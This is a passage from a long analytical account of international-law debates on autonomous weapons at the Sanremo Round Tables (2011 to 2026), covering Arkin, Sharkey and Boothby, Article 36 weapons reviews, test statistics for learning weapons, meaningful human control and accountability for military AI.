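He wrongly dated the survey to 2005 and said that it covered returning troops. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team worked between 28 August and 3 October 2006, while the troops were still in Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported a sample of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

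Arkin's figure of 45 per cent is also hard to match. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the soldiers' answers from the same survey. Of the 1,320 soldiers, 581 (44 per cent) said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The remaining 56 per cent did not say so, eleven points more than in Arkin's version. One possible explanation is that Warner and colleagues divided by everyone surveyed, which would count a soldier who skipped the question as unwilling.

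Either figure supports Arkin's general point, as do other survey answers. JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Fewer troops admitted to acting on such attitudes. In Warner and colleagues' data, 13 per cent of soldiers said they had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 per cent said they had needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant.

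Warner and colleagues also reported a result that is awkward for Arkin's argument, which *The Lancet* published five days before the Round Table opened. Officers in Iraq spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from war films with their own troops. Before this training, 36 per cent of soldiers sampled from one brigade said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. Three months afterwards, 59 per cent of a second sample said they would. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5 per cent.

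The soldiers were reporting on themselves and had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may not explain the whole change. Still, if an hour or so of discussion caused even part of it, training could raise the human standard that Arkin's robots had to beat. However, the best predictor of misconduct was how much heavy combat a soldier had seen, which is a reason to send machines into the worst of the fighting.

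Those machines need not be autonomous, however, because the operator of a remote-controlled weapon is also out of danger and can afford to wait. Yaari, the head of Rafael, described a helicopter gunner who fired a missile at a truck about six kilometres away that was suspected of carrying terrorists. In the last seconds, the gunner saw a television crew's sign on the truck through the camera in the missile's nose and steered the missile into the ground. Yaari wanted a person in control throughout every mission. Kellenberger cited studies suggesting that distance makes abuse more likely, which weakens the case for remote control a little. Even so, Arkin compared his robot with a soldier under fire, and a calm operator with the same sensors would have been a harder test.

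### Sharkey's reply

Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, accepted that autonomous targeting was not always illegal. He thought that using it in a desert or at sea, with few civilians present, might differ little from firing a cruise missile. But he objected that no existing or foreseeable machine could tell civilians from combatants or make decisions about proportionality.

A programmer can easily write the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer then needs a precise specification of a civilian, and Sharkey could not find one in the law. He read the 1949 Geneva rules as relying on common sense, while Additional Protocol I in essence defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The machine would also need good vision software. In 2011 such software could recognise a human shape, but it could mistake a mannequin or a dancing bear for a person, and face recognition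 worked only if people stood still long enough.

Even with good eyesight, the machine must also reason about what is going on. In Gómez's case, the guerrillas' behaviour made them targets, not their clothes. Sharkey called software with this kind of understanding "hope ware". He saw no evidence that anyone would ever produce it, and thought it might take hundreds of years if they did.

Sharkey described a war that State A is winning with remote-controlled drones until State B jams their radio and satellite signals. State A also has drones that can attack without a link, though they may not distinguish civilians from soldiers. Sharkey doubted that a government would accept defeat rather than use them, especially if State B had already released its own. Jamming would also have prevented Yaari's gunner from sparing the truck, which required a working link to the missile.

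This is persuasive as a prediction but weaker as a legal argument. Sharkey compared the situation with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, in which the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. He suggested that the use of autonomous robots might be defended on similar grounds. But military necessity does not generally excuse a breach of IHL, whose rules already allow for it, and a state that is only losing its advantage is far from having its survival at stake.

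Sharkey concluded that armed autonomous robots were indiscriminate weapons and that the UN should consider prohibiting them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons. His argument does not fully support this conclusion. If such a robot might lawfully attack a warship far out at sea, the problem is where and how armed forces use it, and banning the whole class would require another reason.

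### Two bookselling programs

Another reason might be that autonomous weapons would meet each other. Sharkey's example was *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 biology book that he said usually sold for about $50. In April 2011 a seller on Amazon was asking $23,698,655.93 for it. Eisen, the biologist who noticed the price, worked out what had happened in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Each day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. Bordeebook then set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if anyone ordered one.

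If bordeebook starts at $50, profnath asks $49.92 and bordeebook moves to $63.42. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. After n rounds the price is therefore

$$P_n = 50 \times 1.268^n$$

With the unrounded factor, that gives about $539 after ten rounds and about $23.9 million after 55. The starting price is an assumption, but the growth rate fits what Eisen saw. Early on he recorded a price of $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at that rate bring it within $50 of the peak.

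Both programs worked as their owners intended, and testing either one against a rival with a steady price would have found no fault. The spiral came from their interaction, because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. Such interactions are hard to test for in weapons, since enemies do not share their software. Eisen also noticed that anyone who worked out the rule could exploit it, and an enemy would have a strong reason to try.

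The example doesn't show whether armed robots would behave like this, or how often. Unlike a price, which can rise without limit, a drone runs out of fuel and ammunition. Eisen pointed out that the programs had no "sanity check", and a simple maximum price would have stopped them. Weapons designers can also limit the area a machine may enter or the number of times it may fire.

Speed matters more. The booksellers' programs completed only one round a day, yet the owners did not correct the price until 19 April, the day after it peaked. Sharkey noted that an experimental American aircraft had flown at about 13,000 miles an hour, so a fault could put it five kilometres off course in less than a second. No supervisor could correct such a fault in time, however sensible the limits had looked beforehand.

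### Boothby on the law of autonomous attack

Boothby began by separating the law on choosing targets from the law that bans certain weapons because of what they are. A soldier's unlawful use of a rifle doesn't make rifles unlawful. He saw no legal difficulty with drones that had a person at the controls. No treaty or customary rule specifically prohibited autonomous attack, so its legality depended on whether the system could comply with the ordinary targeting rules.

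He thought the answer would often be yes for distinction. A state reviewing such an aircraft would ask what its sensors can recognise, what it is meant to attack and where it will operate. If the planners limit the time, the place and the type of target, matching software may be able to keep the attacks to military objectives. An aircraft that searches only for tanks does not have to recognise civilians, so it avoids Sharkey's first problem in such cases.

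The rules on precautions were harder to apply. Article 57 places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Boothby said that nobody plans or decides on the particular attack when an aircraft is truly autonomous. He argued that the duties still apply, because people still plan the mission and commanders still decide when and in what conditions to launch it. The system must therefore allow somebody to meet the duties in another way.

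The simplest way to comply is to keep a person involved, either to approve each attack or to monitor the machine's decisions and cancel them when necessary. Without such a person, the machine would have to judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, and Boothby knew of no technology that could do this. He saw less difficulty with the duty to warn civilians, since the rule did not require a warning when surprise mattered and planners could give one in other cases.

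He allowed for attacks with nobody watching only if the planners took the precautions before take-off and their assessment would hold "to an acceptable level of confidence" for the whole search. This could work in places far from civilians, or where planners could tell in advance that the harm would not be excessive.

The longer an autonomous aircraft searches for targets, the less its operators can rely on a planner's advance check. Suppose a planner checks at dawn that a stretch of desert is empty and sends an aircraft to look for tanks. If it attacks within the hour, the check is probably still good. If it searches until evening, refugees may have stopped beside the tanks, with nobody watching who could call off the attack. Boothby suggested that future machines might detect such a change.

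He also refused to say that only people could ever make these judgements. If a machine could make them properly, letting it do so would not in itself breach the law. For the time being, however, the British defence ministry expected to keep a person in the loop.

This legal test is stricter than Arkin's. Arkin would accept a robot that did less harm overall than soldiers. IHL applies to each attack, so an army could not defend an indiscriminate strike by showing that its robots did less harm on average than its infantry.

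### What progress in AI has changed

Several technical claims from 2011 are now out of date. Sharkey assumed that a programmer would have to define a civilian in code, but modern AI systems learn mostly from examples and do not need a coded definition. His account of machine vision is also outdated, as is his guess that it might take hundreds of years to develop machines that can reason about a situation. By 2026 an ordinary commercial AI model could describe what the people in a photograph were doing and explain why one of them might be dangerous. Arkin's estimate of ten to twenty years for the abilities he wanted was much closer.

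Kellenberger's categories no longer fit as well, because today's systems usually learn during training and then stay fixed in use. A weapon built this way would have learned its behaviour, like the autonomous weapons he described, but would not necessarily adapt on the battlefield.

The legal problem has changed less. Somebody has to label the examples, and lawyers disagree about the labels, for instance about when a civilian who helps fighters becomes a target. The problem is worse for proportionality, because there is no agreed set of right answers to test software against. Software can now do what Boothby thought no machine could, at least in the sense that it can compare civilian harm with military advantage and produce a written justification. But in 2014 Noam Lubell still found lawyers divided over whether to count indirect harm at all. An army therefore can't measure how often its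 software's assessments of excessive harm are correct in the way it can measure how often the software recognises a tank.

Sharkey's argument about jamming has also become stronger as drones have improved at working without an operator, because commanders lose less by cutting the link.

### The closing speeches

Spoerri (2011), in *Round table on new weapon technologies and IHL*, acknowledged that the speakers had often been unsure of the facts, but he did not want to overstate the problem. He said that most lawyers cannot fly an aeroplane but still know what bombing does. He was more troubled by the lack of information about weapons already in use. Nobody seemed to know for certain how many civilians drones had killed or injured, which made it hard to judge whether the attacks were lawful.

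He was confident that a human being always switches the robot on, and that this person and their side in the conflict are responsible for the decision, however long before the attack they made it. He compared the robot to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", where both the apprentice and the sorcerer were to blame. Arkin agreed that nobody could ever say "the robot did it".

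It is easier to hold states responsible for autonomous weapons than to hold individuals responsible. A state answers for how its armed forces use their weapons. To convict a person of a war crime, a court normally has to find intent or knowledge, and an officer who activated a well-tested weapon may have had neither when it fired on a bus. The victims' families might then have a claim against the state without any individual being criminally liable. Spoerri did not resolve this problem, but he said that states would have to ban any new weapon that proved inherently indiscriminate.

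Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, whose remarks come last in the published volume, thought that some of the discussion of new weapons had followed "a gut feeling" shaped by the media and Hollywood. He agreed with the speakers who saw no need for a new treaty. He said that machines that attack on pre-set signals were not new, and that the legality of naval mines triggered by a ship's sound or magnetism was uncontested. But he thought that distinction, already demanding with conventional weapons, would plainly be harder for autonomous ones.

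The comparison with mines also supports the case for rules specific to autonomous weapons, because governments have not always found the general law sufficient for weapons that fire without anyone choosing the moment. States agreed special rules for contact mines at sea in 1907, and most have since banned anti-personnel mines.

Heintschel von Heinegg wanted to keep political and other non-legal considerations out of legal analysis. Boothby also left ethics to others, but he ended his talk by wondering whether it could ever be acceptable for a machine alone to decide whom to attack. For Arkin, the answer depended on whether fewer civilians would die. Setting such questions aside is good practice for a lawyer applying existing rules, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to support new ones, because the case for banning a weapon that armies could use lawfully has to come from outside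 existing law.

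## Weapons review and human control: the meetings of 2016, 2019 and 2026

A government needs to know whether its army could use a weapon lawfully before deciding whether to support a ban on it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to find this out, and the 39th Round Table spent its first afternoon, in September 2016, on this duty. The speeches appear in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017).

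Under the article, as the ICRC (2016) summarised it, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

### From request to approval

For the purposes of weapons review, a weapon is "new" if it is new to the state. Marie Van Hoofstat, the secretary of Belgium's review commission, said that it examines every weapon Belgium does not yet own, as well as any accessory that changes how an existing weapon works. Gilles Giacca, an ICRC lawyer, added new uses for old equipment, and weapons a state already has when it joins a treaty that might affect them. William Boothby, by then retired from the Royal Air Force, counted any capability that a state uses or designs to cause injury or damage, including computer code. Van Hoofstat also acknowledged that Belgian troops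 in coalitions sometimes used munitions lent by allies, and that in the cases she knew of nobody had reviewed them.

The article leaves the procedure to each state. Belgium's commission consists of military lawyers, a doctor and a disarmament specialist, and calls in technical experts for each case. Britain has no commission. Colonel Richard Batty said three military lawyers, one from each service, do the work, and two of them sign each opinion. They advise before the ministry pays for development, before it commits to buying, and when the equipment enters service. Belgium develops no weapons, and nobody knows which model its ministry will buy until it awards a contract. The commission can therefore finish a review only after that, when a refusal would be expensive.

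The Belgian commission then asks four questions. The first is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Van Hoofstat said this question had never caused much difficulty, since only a weapon that nobody could aim at all would fail outright. Richard Moyes, who runs a London group named Article 36 after the rule, pointed to the large grey area between such a weapon and an accurate one, which includes most of the weapons whose use in cities worries people.

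The second question, on superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, takes the longest. Reviewers ask whether a comparable weapon could achieve the same military purpose with less injury, and even the doctor can hardly measure pain. In the late 1990s the ICRC ran a project to base the test on medical data such as death rates. Major-General Blaise Cathcart, Canada's senior military lawyer, found the data useful but said that Canada had rejected the project because it gave too little weight to military necessity. Moyes replied that if reviewers always weigh wounds against necessity, they can hardly ever call a type of wound unacceptable in itself.

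The third question is whether the weapon would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Cathcart thought this threshold extremely high and doubted that even the burning of Kuwait's oil fields in 1991 had met it. The last question is whether a specific treaty or national law restricts the weapon.

Weapons reviews depend on evidence. Batty described himself as "a bit cynical" about manufacturers' figures and wanted Britain to run its own tests. Belgium often can't afford its own tests, so its commission relies on the supplier and on whatever allies will share. Giacca pointed out that a buyer also can't simply adopt the seller's review, because the two states may have joined different treaties or may interpret the same one differently.

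The commission can find a weapon lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions, but its opinion is only advice to the chief of defence. Restrictions matter most in practice. Cathcart gave the example of a powerful loudspeaker that can hail distant ships but can also burst eardrums at close range. Canadian forces may use it for hailing but not as a weapon. According to Batty, outright refusals should be very rare because the lawyers are involved from the start and can have a design changed. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how strict a country's reviews are.

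### Who has to review, and who does

The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. Michael Meier, an army lawyer who had led the American delegation at the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, said that his country had no treaty duty to do so because it never joined the Protocol. Boothby thought that every state had a legal obligation to review its weapons. Giacca found the evidence for a customary duty unclear, but considered it arguable that the duty follows from the Geneva Conventions, which require states to ensure respect for IHL.

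The bans themselves are less disputed than the duty to review weapons. Christine Beerli, then the ICRC's vice-president, described the rules against indiscriminate weapons and superfluous injury as customary law, so a state outside the Protocol breaks the law if it uses such a weapon, whether or not it had to review it first. The environmental rule is more contested. Meier said that American reviewers do not apply the Protocol's rule, though they do apply a 1976 treaty against using the environment as a weapon.

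Peter Herby, an arms adviser to the Norwegian Red Cross, counted only "a dozen or so" states with a formal review procedure, which Beerli called deplorable. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, vice-president of the Russian Association of International Law, searched Russian legislation and asked officials, retired officers and arms executives, but found no sign of an Article 36 review in Russia. In the 1970s, a Soviet delegate had assured the conference drafting the Protocol that all states had the means to check their weapons.

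He did find that arms exporters have a commercial reason to respect the law, since an illegal product would embarrass their customers. But the executive he spoke to had excluded nuclear and strategic weapons, which Russia does not export.

States that do review weapons keep the results secret. Boothby accepted the complaint that governments are policing themselves, but saw no realistic alternative. Batty ruled out an international database or independent inspection, but favoured openness about procedure. Britain had published its procedure and in 2015 hosted a forum at Shrivenham, where its reviewers work, so that states could compare methods. Such openness helps countries that want to start reviewing weapons, but it doesn't let outsiders judge the quality of a particular review.

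Herby said that up to 38 per cent of some widely used cluster bomblets had failed to explode even in tests. In Laos, about 80 million unexploded bomblets remained on the ground, and they caused most of the estimated 20,000 casualties from leftover explosives after 1974. Moyes recalled a government that told its parliament it had carefully weighed the military value of cluster munitions against the risk to civilians. When asked, the government had no data on civilian harm in the places where it had used them.

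Herby wondered how many lives stricter reviews might have saved. But even a strict review looks at intended use, and Moyes noted that patterns of harm often appear only after years of fighting. He wanted states to collect data on this harm and use it in their reviews. Meier replied that the United States re-examines a weapon when a modification changes its function. This practice would not cover an unmodified weapon, even if evidence against it accumulated.

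### A learning weapon under review

Meier said that an autonomous weapon would be much easier to approve for an empty desert than for a city. Suppose an army wants a drone to search a stretch of desert for tanks and attack them without human approval, using software that learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures.

The early steps are simple. The army must hold a review because it is acquiring something it has never had. No treaty specifically bans such drones. If the army already fires the same warhead at tanks, there is little new to consider about injury or the environment.

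For an ordinary missile, the review could almost end at this point. Van Hoofstat, Cathcart and Meier all left proportionality to the commander who later orders the attack. Giacca argued that an autonomous weapon changes this because it selects targets itself. Reviewers therefore need a very high level of confidence, before the weapon is deployed, that it will distinguish a tank from a tractor, recognise a crew that has surrendered and break off the attack if civilians arrive.

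Meier asked whether that would take ten thousand tests or ten million. Statistics gives part of the answer. If the software makes a mistake with probability $p$ each time it examines a vehicle, the chance of $n$ independent tests without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a perfect test record leaves plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without an error, the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that the software errs less than once in about 3,300 vehicles. If the army's drones examine 1,000 vehicles a day, the software could still make a mistake every three or four days. After ten million tests without an error, the limit would be at most one mistake in about nine years.

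That figure holds only if the tests resemble the battlefield. Testing a system on a million simulated tractors shows little about how it will handle a tractor towing a long pipe if no test picture looked like that. With a learned system, it is hard to tell from the program which features of a vehicle it relies on, so the testers may not know which unusual cases to try. The enemy will look for those cases. Giacca also pointed out that no standard methods existed for testing such weapons, and that they become less predictable as they become more complex.

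The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews, which Giacca presented in Sanremo, covers weapons modified after approval. When a rifle gets a new sight, the reviewers can concentrate on the sight. But if the enemy changes its camouflage and the army retrains the drone's software, the drone may react differently to vehicles that it used to identify correctly. The old test results then no longer prove much, and the army has to repeat the tests. A drone that kept learning in flight would be a bigger problem, because the weapon that attacked would not be quite the one that the reviewers had approved.

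The state would probably approve the weapon with restrictions. It could be used only in this desert, only against tanks, and only for a few hours at a time, and its software could not be changed without a new review. If the effects remain too uncertain, Giacca said, the state may have to limit or even remove the weapon's autonomy.

Cathcart didn't think uncertainty was a special problem, because armies already give deadly weapons to very young people whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. He wanted reviewers to decide on the balance of probabilities. This is partly fair, since no army demands certainty from its infantry, but drones with the same software all have the same flaw, whereas two soldiers rarely make the same mistake for the same reason. The law also sets no acceptable error rate, so each state has to choose one, and does so in secret.

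### How much human control

The 42nd Round Table, on 4–6 September 2019, returned to the problem. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Newsletter N. 80* (2019) reported more than 200 participants, 34 speakers and eight panels. It was a good time to discuss autonomous weapons because the Group of Governmental Experts (2019), the CCW body dealing with them, had finished that year's session in Geneva two weeks earlier.

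The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's programme, *Whither the human in armed conflict?* (2019), lists a session in which Moyes and Meier were to say what kind of human control the law and ethics required in a scenario with autonomous weapons. The two had already set out different answers in 2016.

Meier answered by citing the American policy that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise that judgement through design, testing, training and orders, so nobody necessarily has to approve each shot. Senior officials examine such a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, with a legal review each time. He added that autonomy can protect civilians, for example when a homing munition hits its target more accurately.

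Moyes agreed that some autonomous functions had made force more predictable. He was worried about the meaning of the word "attack", because the law requires commanders to make judgements about each attack. A commander who sends a drone to search one valley for an hour can picture what it will meet there. If a drone searches a whole province for a month and the army calls this a single attack, one decision made at the start could cover hundreds of strikes. Moyes therefore wanted states to agree on a sufficient level of human control, with limits on the area and time that one attack can cover.

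This argument is better than most of those from 2011 because it doesn't depend on how well machines see or reason. The obvious reply is that a commander who can't foresee whom the drone will meet already violates the duty to take precautions. That is probably right in the extreme case, but a commander can't work out from that duty whether the limit is an hour, a day or a week.

The ICRC takes a position close to Moyes's. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), published a month before the meeting, called for human control over weapons and the use of force on both legal and ethical grounds. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, separates the legal grounds from the ethical ones. It argues that armies should use autonomous systems only as far as they can show that the systems allow them to meet every legal constraint, which may or may not require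 a person in the loop. Other reasons for keeping a person involved, such as the dignity of the people under attack or the danger that war becomes politically easier to wage, do not concern control over the weapon. The distinction is useful because better software could weaken the legal objection without affecting the one about dignity.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) was the next attempt to be more specific, and set out to identify the practical elements of human control. Netta Goussac, the ICRC lawyer who chaired the session, co-wrote it. This shows an overlap in the people working on the question, but not that the discussion in Sanremo shaped the report.

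### AI that advises, and who answers for its mistakes

Another session in 2019 covered AI that informs military decisions but leaves the attack to people. Heather Harrison Dinniss, of the Swedish Defence University, spoke on the limits IHL sets when commanders use AI to choose targets or detain people. Andrea Farrés Jiménez presented a prize-winning essay on SKYNET, an American programme that searched phone records for suspected militants. The essay was subtitled "Why we should not let artificial intelligence lead the way".

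*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as already part of intelligence, targeting and decision support in armed forces worldwide. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared AI decision-support systems with autonomous weapons because governments had mostly discussed rules for the weapons. It is unclear whether Article 36 covers a program that only ranks possible targets. The program itself injures nobody, but an army that builds its attacks around the rankings has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

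A person who formally makes a decision may not have time to think about it. An officer who receives 100 recommendations in an hour has 36 seconds for each. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) therefore called for a moratorium until states had met several conditions. Armies would have to keep the speed and scale of their systems within what users can mentally handle, and ensure that life-and-death decisions were not automatic in practice.

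The 2025 Call to Action is much briefer. In it, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law recommends using AI tools only with human oversight and after accurate audits for demographic bias. The recommendation is part of a list of measures on gender and followed a panel discussion of bias in military AI. Because it refers to "tools", it also covers software that only gives advice.

An audit of this kind can find errors that don't show in an average. Suppose a program wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilians as fighters. If young men are a quarter of the civilian population, it may be marking 4 per cent of them and nobody else. To discover this, an army needs to know who the people it attacked were. The same panel wanted after-action reviews to record the sex and gender of those affected. Removing the bias would not be enough to make the program safe, since the program could still make the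 same number of mistakes, spread evenly among civilians. The recommendation leaves open who should carry out the audit and how much oversight is enough.

Responsibility for a mistake depends partly on the review. If a commander sends the desert drone into a town, the commander is at fault, because the approval didn't cover towns. If the drone hits a bus in the desert while everyone is following the rules, the people who tested, approved and bought it have more to explain. Giacca placed the duty to ensure lawful use first on the state that develops the technology. With an advisory program, the officer who accepted the recommendation is easy to identify but may have had no real chance to check it. As long as reviews are secret, the victims can't find out which of these happened.

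### New rules or better use of the old ones

In 2016, Boothby made the best case for existing law. He said that a machine that seeks out targets and decides whether to attack them should already fail a review, because no known technology could make the judgements that Article 57 requires. He asked what the ban that Human Rights Watch had called for in 2012 would add. He thought states would do better to ensure that everyone carried out reviews properly.

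That works only while the machines are not good enough. As the software improves, the legal obstacle shrinks, and the decision to field such weapons passes to reviewers whose reasons outsiders cannot read. A treaty requiring human control would still apply however good the software became. Its critics can answer that this is its flaw, because a fixed rule might one day keep armies from using a weapon that spares more civilians. Batty warned against ruling out useful defensive technology.

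Moyes wanted to combine the two approaches. States would agree on an international standard of human control, and national reviewers would test each new weapon against it, with flexible guidance on how to do so. He argued that reviews alone could never produce a common standard because they are secret, and that recent advances in weapons law had come from doctors, campaigners and international organisations with evidence of harm. Cathcart, who defended reviews, also considered treaties a separate and valuable tool. The combined approach is the most convincing of those proposed in 2016, though it would still rely on governments to review their own weapons honestly.

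The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Sanremo Round Table* announced that the 49th meeting, in September 2026, would discuss wars that mix traditional and modern methods. It said IHL needed to keep pace through new doctrine and procedures, the adaptation of "human and technological capabilities", and closer attention to law and ethics at every stage of military training. Armed forces can do these things without a new treaty.

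Governments discuss new rules mainly in Geneva. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that governments have debated autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 through a group of government experts.

Nothing in the published record shows that Sanremo influenced these talks. Some people, including Meier, took part in both debates, but ideas also came to Sanremo from Geneva. In 2016, for example, the Italian disarmament ambassador, Vinicio Mati, told the Round Table about the plan to create the expert group.

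Reviewers test a weapon against the law that binds their own state. If a treaty limits autonomy in weapons, reviewers in the countries that join it will have to apply those limits. They can ignore limits that appear only in a political declaration because, as Boothby said in 2016, texts that are not law do not supply the criteria for a review.
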